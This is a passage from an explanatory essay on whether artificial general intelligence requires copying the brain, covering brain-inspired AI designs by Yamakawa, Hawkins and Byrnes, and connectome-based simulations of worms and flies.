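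Yamakawa's design keeps the brain's flow of information between mid-sized circuits. His smallest unit is a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of mostly the same type in one region. A receiving neuron can recognise chemically which type of neuron is contacting it, so he thinks a programmer can treat the signal from such a group as a single variable. He leaves out processes inside the neuron, such as metabolism, because they would complicate the design and require more computing power. He also rejects coarser plans, with one module for the whole neocortex and another for the hippocampus, as too vague to reproduce what a brain does.

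A diagram of these circuits doesn't show what each one computes, and for most regions nobody knows. Yamakawa proposes to infer it in three steps. A researcher first gathers what is known about a region's anatomy and decides what the region does overall. The researcher then divides that function among the region's circuits in as many ways as the anatomy allows. Finally, the researcher rejects any division that conflicts with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. For the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, one division has two circuits. The first estimates the value of each action, and the second, made of dopamine neurons, calculates δ. A programmer who isn't a neuroscientist can write both components.

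If the researcher misjudges what a region does in the first step, every division will start from the wrong function, and the final check may not reveal the mistake. Yamakawa concedes that treating a brain like an engineered product might not work, but he expects it to, because evolved mechanisms often have a purpose. Those purposes may not divide neatly between parts, however, since one molecule can have several jobs, as in Rosa Cao's examples.

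The anatomical evidence also comes from different species, mainly humans for the neocortex but often rodents and other primates for other regions. When two contradictory accounts of a region both pass review, the project's database keeps both. This is less of a problem for an engineer than for someone copying the brain, because an engineer can build both versions and keep the one that works better, even if the brain uses neither.

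Yamakawa expects generality to come from merging components written for different tasks. If two teams have written different components for the same circuit, they can use the shared anatomy to decide which ones to combine. This was still a plan in 2021. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI agents (programs that plan and act to reach a goal), based on the functions and connections of mid-sized regions of the cortex.

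### Hawkins and the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, proposes to model the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that handles most complex thought. He would leave out the older structures beneath it, which supply drives such as hunger. He argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world but has no goals of its own, so a machine based on it would not inherit human goals.

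Hawkins builds on a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that all areas of the neocortex use versions of one algorithm. Hawkins thinks this algorithm runs in each cortical column, a narrow piece of tissue that spans the thickness of the neocortex. He accepts that columns vary but thinks they have much in common. If so, an engineer who understood one column could repeat its design thousands of times without studying every area separately.

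According to his Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns models of whole objects by storing which features it finds at which locations. It does this with neurons similar to grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, a program in which "learning modules" take the place of columns and share their results through a common protocol. For example, a touch sensor connected to a module might detect a curved rim, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a glass in many orientations. If the sensor then moves down a few centimetres and detects a handle, the module rules out every possibility that has a smooth surface there.

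*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty, which can track thousands of such possibilities, recognised a varied set of complex three-dimensional objects and worked out their orientations. Its implementation was not meant to be biologically realistic. The result suggests that an engineer can reproduce at least one ability from a theory of the cortex without modelling the cells. However, recognising objects is far from general intelligence, and *The Thousand Brains Project* calls Monty a simple, first-generation system.

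### Byrnes's learner and its teacher

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also treats the neocortex as a general learner but thinks other parts of the brain must guide what it learns. He divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem" includes the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and by his estimate makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. It produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution has largely fixed and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes thinks these signals explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains are built in much the same way.

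The theory has to explain how fixed rules can respond to ideas that did not exist when those rules evolved. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because the steering subsystem detects a hint of danger in a safe setting. An assessor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come before laughter. Years later, a joke can produce a similar pattern and make the person laugh.

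An engineer following Byrnes would discard everything a particular adult has learned, along with most human drives. The machine would need the learning algorithms and a few drives to get it started, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Byrnes argues that social instincts are not necessary for general intelligence, because some people with very unusual social instincts are highly intelligent. He does not recommend leaving them out, because he expects a machine without them to be dangerous.

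He also thinks building a brain-like AGI requires much less knowledge than explaining a brain. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* compares the builder to someone who knows how to train a network to recognise images. Explaining a brain would also require the equivalent of working out what every part of the trained network does and the physics of the chips it runs on.

A rough calculation supports the distinction between principles and details. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Storing the connections of a human brain takes about 1.2 petabytes, some 1.5 million times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, and growth and learning must produce most of them. The learning algorithms may still be hard to find. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry may contribute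 much of what is needed to build a brain.

Asterisk cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues in support of Byrnes. The study found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The reasoning is that a set of fixed instincts would need many specialised parts, while a general learner could work with fewer. But the finding also suggests that the steering subsystem would be very hard to reproduce in full. Byrnes's plan works only if AGI needs a small part of it, and he admits that he doesn't know exactly which part.

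Some neuroscientists doubt that the cortex starts out as untrained as he believes. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals that have never opened their eyes. The retina produces waves of activity before the eyes open, and these may do some of the training. But if evolution built much of the cortex's starting structure, an engineer would have to discover that structure as well as the learning algorithms.

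### Birds and aeroplanes

When nature has already solved a problem, engineers often solve it without copying nature's solution. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, points out that nobody learned to build aircraft by scanning birds. Water filters were not made by scanning kidneys, and submarines do not look much like fish. He doesn't object to taking hints from the brain, but thinks it would be very strange if machine intelligence closely resembled ours.

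The aeroplane is the usual example, and its designers had advantages that AI researchers lack. They can calculate the lift of a wing with the formula

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. For a wing of 50 square metres moving at 14 metres a second, with an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and C equal to 0.6, the lift is about 3,500 newtons, enough to hold up 360 kilograms. Feathers and flapping do not appear in the formula. The Wright brothers used an early version of it and corrected its numbers by testing small wings in a wind tunnel. They could also tell whether they had succeeded, because an aircraft either stays up or doesn't.

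No comparable formula shows which features of a brain matter, like the area of a wing, and which can be left out, like feathers. There is also no agreed test of general intelligence. An aeroplane reproduces only one of a bird's abilities, flight, and can't perch on a twig or find its own food. An AGI has to do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, so its designers can't pick the easiest one. The analogy shows that a natural example can lead to a machine that works quite differently, but it doesn't show whether dendrites or neuromodulators can be left out.

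### Which would come first

Copying the brain makes most sense for people who have no theory of intelligence, but making the copy might give them one. The brain's functional core is the smallest set of parts and processes that its capacities depend on. If researchers could isolate this core, they could build an AI from it directly. Otherwise they would have to copy everything that might matter, which is much harder. Partial understanding should therefore lead to brain-inspired AGI before anyone completes an emulation.

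Byrnes makes this argument in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He expects that researchers trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms well enough to build AGI, and that somebody would build it before the emulation was ready.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes: AI designed from the ground up, AI loosely based on the brain, and emulation of a particular person's brain. Brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding than emulation, which needs more detail and probably more computing power. Both rely on neuroscience, so work on emulation will often help brain-inspired AI too. But Eth argues that emulation probably requires tiny probes that can study large numbers of living synapses from the inside, and that developing these probes would favour emulation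 over brain-inspired AI.

The difficulty of emulating learning is the strongest reason to expect emulation to come later. A copy with fixed synapses might respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories or acquire a skill. To make it learn, modellers would need the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, which designers of brain-inspired AI also want to know. Even if AGI took over the analysis, some laboratory work would remain slow. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole procedure on mice before using it on a human brain. AGI might therefore come first and make emulation possible.

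Tyler adds that the comparison with emulating an old computer is misleading. An old computer's program is complicated, but the emulator is fairly simple. In a brain, he thinks, most of the complexity comes from the fine structure of the tissue and from the environment, which together organise the larger structure, so the emulator would be the difficult part. A copied adult brain would already be educated, but Tyler replies that an AI can learn quickly from data on the internet or in a virtual world.

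Supporters of copying can cite Sandberg and Bostrom's point that knowing the rules for each part is not the same as having a theory of intelligence. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes tentatively associates this view with the AI researcher known as Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson. Modellers could fit a flexible equation to each type of neuron, including how the neuron changes with experience, without knowing why the equation works. If a brain assembled from these equations could think, they would have AGI before anyone understood it.

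The argument about order also fails to separate knowing which parts of the brain matter from knowing how to arrange them. A modeller might learn that the functional core includes spikes, changing synapses and adenosine, but not the positions of individual molecules, and still not know how to arrange those parts. If Byrnes is right that the cortex begins almost untrained, the right learning rules could produce the arrangement, and nobody would need to copy a real brain's connections. But if much of the arrangement is innate and intricate, a map of a real brain might be the only practical source for it, and copying could come first.

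The order in which partial results arrive also matters. A commenter who supports mapping whole brains, replying to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, objects to treating all partial emulations alike and would ask what each one makes possible. A wiring map might bring emulation much closer while revealing little about how the cortex learns. An accurate model of how a synapse changes during learning could help with both.

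### AI built without a model of the brain

So far, the ground-up route is well ahead of the other two. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of biological ones, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes little to the brain, as Asterisk notes. By about 2020, many researchers had accepted Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using enormous amounts of computing and data beat hand-crafted details, including those borrowed from brains. Asterisk suggests that neuroscience may still help researchers work out which signals an AI should learn from.

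The resulting systems can do a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still direct them. More open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both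 results.

People disagree about whether any of these systems is AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that it is, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argued before Astra's release that benchmarks hide large gaps in how well language models plan and carry out long projects on their own. He expects AGI to need a more brain-like design that keeps learning. Others think a large enough language model might know so much that it wouldn't need to keep learning.

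A transformer has no dendrites or adenosine, so a machine does not need them for anything a transformer can do. If a current transformer or a successor qualifies as AGI, then AGI does not require copying a brain. If none does, what is missing could be a principle, such as continual learning, or something in the biology that nobody has thought to include. These systems also learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their success does not show that the same methods would produce general intelligence without people to learn from.

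It also doesn't show that any of the brain-inspired plans would be enough for AGI, since nobody has built one from Yamakawa's circuits, Hawkins's columns or Byrnes's two systems. It is even weaker evidence of how much detail a copied brain needs. A jet flies without feathers, but a pigeon can't fly without its flight feathers. Similarly, a language model can work without adenosine, but a copied brain might not, because the rest of the brain evolved to work with it.

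## Whether a wiring diagram determines what a brain does

Attempts to copy a brain start with its connectome, because microscopes can already capture wiring almost completely, at least in small animals. The connectome can be written as a table with a row and a column for every neuron. The entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. For the fruit fly, researchers can usually add a sign to each entry, because software predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases and so whether it excites or inhibits its targets. One fly map covers about 127,000 neurons, so its table has about 16 billion entries. More than 99 per cent of them are zero, because the neurons share only about 50 million synapses.

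Besides the ion channels and diffusing chemicals discussed earlier, the table leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse, as Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Even whether a synapse excites or inhibits can be ambiguous. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that some cells in the mammalian retina release both an inhibitory transmitter and one that is often excitatory. In the worm, a neuron called AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases another.

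In the formal definition of emulation given earlier, a rule f updates the brain's state from one moment to the next. A connectome specifies only part of f. If the wiring is specific enough, almost any sensible values for the rest might produce the right behaviour. Otherwise, two brains with the same connectome could do quite different things. Experiments on worms and flies have now tested this directly.

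### The worm's map and its missing emulation

The 1986 map of the worm's 302 neurons, the first connectome, took John White and colleagues 15 years. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues note that it was a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It also had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, people who tried to complete the map often assumed without good reason that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms. Their wiring is much the same, though some synapses differ even between genetically identical animals.

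Nobody has produced a generally accepted emulation of the worm from these maps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can make a simulated body crawl. But biologists have electrically recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the programmers estimated the others from related channels in different species. The simulated neurons also receive no sensation from the body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes the senses and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement, but not the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning to avoid harmful smells.

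Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who wants to build a digital brain from small animals, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the failure shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure alone doesn't establish this, because very few people have tried and the early projects lacked the tools to record from many neurons at once. To find out what the wiring leaves undetermined, researchers had to compare it with the signals that travel through a worm.

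### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues engineered worms in which every neuron responds to one colour of light and glows when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and aimed a pulse of light lasting a third to half a second at a single neuron. They watched which other neurons became more or less active over the next 30 seconds, then moved on to another neuron. With 113 worms, they tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

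In 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. The signal may have passed through other neurons on the way, so a response doesn't imply a direct connection and shouldn't be compared with the synapse count between the two neurons. Randi and colleagues instead built a simulation using connection strengths from the connectome, signs inferred from gene activity, and standard assumptions about how neurons behave. They stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the responses with those in the real worms.

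Pairs with larger simulated responses also had larger real responses on average, but the simulation was poor at predicting how strongly each pair would respond. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, and the simulation scored below 0. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no reliable response, while some pairs that should barely have interacted responded strongly.

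The simulation might have failed because its connection strengths and signs were wrong. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted both to fit the measured responses, without adding connections absent from the map. The fit improved but remained poor. They then tested 18 mutant worms whose neurons cannot properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides. These small protein-like molecules can diffuse between cells without a synapse. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better than signals in normal worms did, as one would expect if some signals in normal worms travel outside the wiring.

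The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it still activated three types of neuron to which it has no strong route on the map. The shortest routes depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four individual connectomes. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. Among all the pairs of neurons, 53 showed responses in normal worms but not in the mutants, so they probably communicate only by diffusion. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, so a modeller can't treat neuropeptides merely as a slow background influence.

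Diffusion explains only part of the mismatch, since the fit was still poor in the mutants. Some of the rest probably comes from the simulation's simple neurons and some from the worms, whose responses varied from trial to trial and occasionally changed sign. The engineered worms also moved at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, instead of the normal 0.15. But the measured responses were better than the connectome at predicting which neurons' activity rises and falls together in an unstimulated worm, so the measurements were probably not mostly noise.

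The worm's neural activity may also be unusually hard to predict from its wiring. The worm is about a millimetre long, so a signalling molecule can drift across its head quickly. Randi and colleagues suggest that a mammal's larger brain might limit the speed and reach of such signals. Most of the worm's neurons are also thought to respond by degrees rather than spike, so the exact size of each signal matters more than it does in a cell that either fires or doesn't.

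### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Results from the fly are much more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the whole-brain fly model mentioned earlier from little more than the connectome and the predicted neurotransmitters. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, resting at −52 millivolts and firing at −45. They took nearly all the constants from earlier work on flies. The only constant they chose themselves was the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain.

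This figure is how much a spike adds to the target neuron's input for each synapse between the two cells. The added input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but the membrane responds more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so one synapse raises the target's voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 7 millivolts it needs to fire. A model neuron therefore usually responds only when many inputs arrive together or a few neurons fire rapidly, and the connectome determines which neurons can supply this input.

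Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and its mix of strong and weak connections.

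They then used the model to predict what would happen when experimenters activated each of 106 types of neuron in living flies. It predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them did make flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would not make MN9 fire, 4 also made flies lift the proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because only 14 types had any effect. The 10 successes out of 11 are more impressive, because 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that had an effect.

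Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. The figure is 84 per cent without the screen of 106 types, where "no effect" was usually a safe answer. Some of the successes were new discoveries. For example, experiments confirmed the model's prediction that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to mild salt would instead discourage them from extending the proboscis, unless the sugar was strong enough.

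A test on grooming shows why the whole network matters. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active, and two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. The full model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. The second group's direct connections alone would be strong enough if every neuron in it fired 100 times a second. On the model's constants, the average input to aBN1 would then be 78 × 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or about 10.7 millivolts, which is more than the 7 needed to activate it. But in the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets the second group activate it.

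The failures also have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron has no activity to suppress. One such cell, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on a neuropeptide. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever steady inhibition or signalling outside synapses matters, and they cite the worm results as evidence.

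The fly model also had an easier test. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond, and they thought the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. They chose two well-studied circuits that lead from a sense to a movement. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head, most of which have no known joint function. Nobody has tested a fly model that way, so part of the contrast between the two animals may come from the questions rather than the biology.

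### Training the unknown numbers

A simulation can fill in what a connectome leaves out by giving every neuron the same properties, or by finding values that let the network perform its task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelling 64 types of neuron that help a fly detect motion. They pieced together the wiring from partial maps and repeated it across the eye, which has a regular structure. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

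They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and time constant, and that every synapse between the same two types has the same strength. That left 734 unknown numbers. They trained the network on video sequences like an artificial neural network, adjusting these numbers until it could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

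Lappalainen and colleagues trained their networks without recordings of neurons, so comparing the networks with 26 earlier experimental studies is a fair test. Taken together, the networks correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers light or dark for all 32 types whose preference is known. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neuron that respond to movement in a particular direction.

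Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but they were poor at predicting which neurons detect direction. Trained networks also made poor predictions when the wiring diagram showed only which types of neuron connect, and not which individual neurons do. The predictions were also poor when Lappalainen and colleagues grouped all the excitatory types together and all the inhibitory types together. A modeller using this method therefore needs to know the types of neuron as well as the wiring.

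However, when Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task, the networks did not all reach the same solution. They differed in the behaviour of a neuron called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. In some networks it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. Networks in which T4c preferred upward motion did best, but the error was less than 0.4 per cent higher in those where it preferred downward motion. In the latter, two of the cells that feed T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

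The method also requires the modeller to know what the circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, so Lappalainen and colleagues knew what to train the network to do. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do. In principle, a modeller could train the network to reproduce the whole animal's behaviour, but many internal arrangements might produce the same behaviour.

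A wiring diagram can sometimes suggest what neurons do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the shapes of the connections to predict that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system detect the angle of local edges, as part of a circuit for seeing form. The prediction still needed to be tested by experiment. But Seung already knew that the neurons receive signals from the eye, and he knew what edge detectors look like in other animals. A modeller would have much less information of this kind about neurons in the middle of a human brain, several steps from any sense organ or muscle.

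### One wiring diagram, two kinds of behaviour

Two neurons are enough to show how the same connectome can produce different behaviour. Suppose A and B inhibit each other, and each receives a steady outside input of 10 units. Each neuron's firing rate is its gain, g, multiplied by its input after subtracting the other's rate, and it can't fall below zero:

A = g × (10 − B),  B = g × (10 − A)

If g is 0.5, both neurons settle at about 3.3 spikes a second, whatever their starting rates. The effect of a brief extra input to either one soon fades. If g is 2, the balanced state is unstable. The neuron firing slightly faster suppresses the other, which then inhibits it less, until one fires 20 times a second and the other stops. The pair now works as a switch that stores which neuron was ahead. The connectome would be identical in both cases, because the gain depends on the cells' ion channels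 and not on which neurons connect to each other.

Recording from one of the neurons can be enough to determine how both behave. If the modeller knows that both have the same gain and finds A firing at 3.3, the first equation also gives B's rate. If the gains differ, an experimenter can still work out B's behaviour by changing the input to each neuron and recording only from A. In the balanced case, adding one unit to A's input raises A's rate by 0.67, and adding one unit to B's input lowers A's rate by 0.33. The ratio of the second change to the first, ignoring sign, is 0.5, which is B's gain.

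This calculation works only because the modeller already knows how strongly B inhibits A. If that strength were unknown too, the ratio would give only the strength multiplied by B's gain. A strong synapse from a quiet neuron would look the same as a weak synapse from a busy one, so B's rate would remain unknown.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of how well neural activity can be predicted when the wiring is known but the properties of single neurons are not. They used a simulated "teacher" network in place of a real brain, and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the teacher's gains and other single-neuron properties. They then adjusted the student's properties until its activity matched recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the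 neurons they had left out. The student predicted those neurons far better than chance. A student without the teacher's wiring could match the recorded neurons but not predict the others. Two of the teacher networks used real connectomes, one from the circuits that move a fly larva and one from the adult fly's sense of direction.

The number of neurons an experimenter has to record depends on how complicated the activity is, not on the size of the network. In the fly's internal compass, for example, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. Whether the ring contains dozens of neurons or thousands, a single number, the position of the patch, can approximate its state at any moment, and a few well-placed recordings would reveal that position. Experimenters can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to estimate which neurons to record first.

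If the activity of a million neurons follows a few dozen patterns, an experimenter may not need to record most of them to emulate the brain. But a mammal's brain does many different things, and recordings made during one task may reveal little about the neurons it uses for another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes a related problem in circuits that produce rhythms, such as those for walking. Neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike on their own, yet respond differently when the same chemical signal reaches them all. A model fitted to recordings of an animal at rest could therefore match all of them and still predict the wrong activity when the animal becomes excited.

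The theory also assumes a correct and complete map of the connections. Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the worm's connections to a very large number of measurements, but the fit stayed poor, partly because some of the worm's signals don't follow the wiring. More recordings can determine the unknown properties of the connections in a model, but they can't make up for a signal route the model omits.

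### The male fly and the video games

Maps of the fly's nervous system continue to improve. Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of a female's brain, whose first version took 33 person-years to proofread. Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in the United States, has since released a map of a male's entire central nervous system, with help from Google. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Many of the fly's movements depend on neurons that run from the brain into the cord. This is one reason Shiu and colleagues studied feeding, whose motor neurons are in the brain. With the cord included, a modeller can in principle connect the simulated nervous system to the legs and wings of a virtual body.

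Within weeks, programmers had posted videos in which the male fly's connectome seemed to play the video games *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber* or to control a robot. Mineault looked for their source code and concluded that most of what he found did not show a real path from sensation to movement. The programmer of the *Beat Saber* fly acknowledged that it had overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or changed the connectome's own connection strengths through training.

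A flexible program that reads a simulated brain's activity can account for nearly all of the system's performance. Suppose a programmer feeds the picture from a game into simulated fly neurons and trains a second network to turn their activity into button presses. The second network may learn to play as long as the neurons preserve some information about the picture, and it might have learned just as well from neurons connected at random. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test would show whether the fly's wiring matters. If the system plays just as well after the programmer shuffles the wiring and retrains the second network, the fly's particular wiring has not improved its play.

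Mineault still thinks the enthusiasm may produce some science, because a few people are experimenting with more realistic learning and behaviour. But he describes simulating the full loop from the senses to the muscles, through an intact connectome, as an unsolved research problem. The pathways that Shiu and colleagues modelled, from taste to the proboscis and from touch to grooming, are much better evidence than a fly that plays *Doom*, because experimenters checked them against real flies, neuron by neuron.

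### From flies to mammals

The same types of neuron appear in every fly, in much the same places and with much the same connections, and Mineault attributes most of what a fly's circuits do to this inherited wiring. He thinks learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does. The difference is one of degree, because flies learn too, and even the connections in the fly's internal compass change with use. In mammals, the retina and brainstem are probably more like a fly's brain than the cortex is. If Byrnes is right that evolution largely fixed the rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem, a wiring diagram should reveal more about those regions than about the cortex.

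The fly models depended on this similarity between animals. Lappalainen and colleagues could check a neuron in their network against other laboratories' recordings from the same type of neuron in different flies. Randi and colleagues similarly combined results from 113 worms. In the cortex, neurons of the same type in two mice may respond to different things because the mice have had different experiences, so a recording from one mouse can't fill in the missing numbers in a map of another. The experimenter has to record and map the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues call such data sets exceptionally rare.

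The largest wiring diagram for a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons have both recorded activity and a place in this map. It also describes artificial networks that start with wiring based on the map and do better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. Because training changes the strengths of these networks' connections, the results suggest that the cortex's wiring is a good starting point for learning, not that it determines what a particular mouse's cortex does.

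Learning also greatly increases the number of unknowns. Lappalainen and colleagues needed only 734 because neurons of the same type could share their values. If each of the network's 1.5 million connections had its own strength, set by the fly's experience, there would be about 2,000 times as many unknowns. For a human brain, there would be about 100 trillion. A synapse count gives some information about a connection's strength, but nobody yet knows how accurately a modeller can infer strength from a map.

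Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used them as stand-ins for brains and tried to predict their activity from their wiring. When a network had only 10 per cent of its possible connections, knowing which ones existed was enough for good predictions, with a typical correlation of 0.85 between predicted and true activity. When it had 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case.

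Real brains are sparse, which supports the optimists' view. But digit recognition is a single, known task, and most of the cortex has no such task. If maps of mammal brains show the strengths of connections reasonably well, they could preserve much of what the animal has learned. If they don't, the copy would have to learn again from the beginning. It would need rules for changing synapses, which a connectome does not contain because it shows the brain at a single moment.

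## Whether the detail inside and around neurons can be left out

Dendrites, neuromodulators, glia and the rules by which synapses change can all affect behaviour, but if scale separation holds, a simulation may not have to reproduce any of them in full.

In the notation used earlier, x is the brain's full state. Suppose a modeller can calculate a much shorter list of numbers, s, from x, and can find a rule h that predicts each value of s from the one before:

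s(t+1) ≈ h(I, s(t))

If s also determines the output, the modeller can simulate s and ignore the rest of x. If removing part of the brain changes behaviour, s must reflect that part, but the experiment doesn't show whether s needs one number or a million to represent it. People who emphasise the effects of a biological detail and people who emphasise how well simple models perform can therefore both be right.

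### Dendrites

Pyramidal neurons, the commonest excitatory cells in the cortex, have thousands of synapses spread over a branching tree of dendrites. Many of these synapses contain NMDA receptors, channels that magnesium ions block when the membrane is near its resting voltage. They pass much current only if neurotransmitter has arrived and other synapses nearby have already raised the voltage. In a standard equation, the unblocked share of the receptors at a voltage of V millivolts is

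B(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08V))

At −70 millivolts this is about 1.3 per cent, and at −40 it is 12.7 per cent, nearly ten times as much. Twenty inputs that arrive together on one branch can therefore affect the neuron much more than twenty scattered across the dendritic tree, a difference that a point neuron model omits.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how much this complicates a neuron by training artificial networks to imitate one. The neuron was a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Each network received the same spikes and had to predict the cell's voltage, and whether it would fire, at each millisecond.

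A network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but imitating the pyramidal cell took a network five to eight layers deep. The main example network had seven layers of 128 channels each, used the previous 153 milliseconds of input, and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it would assign a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1 per cent of the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

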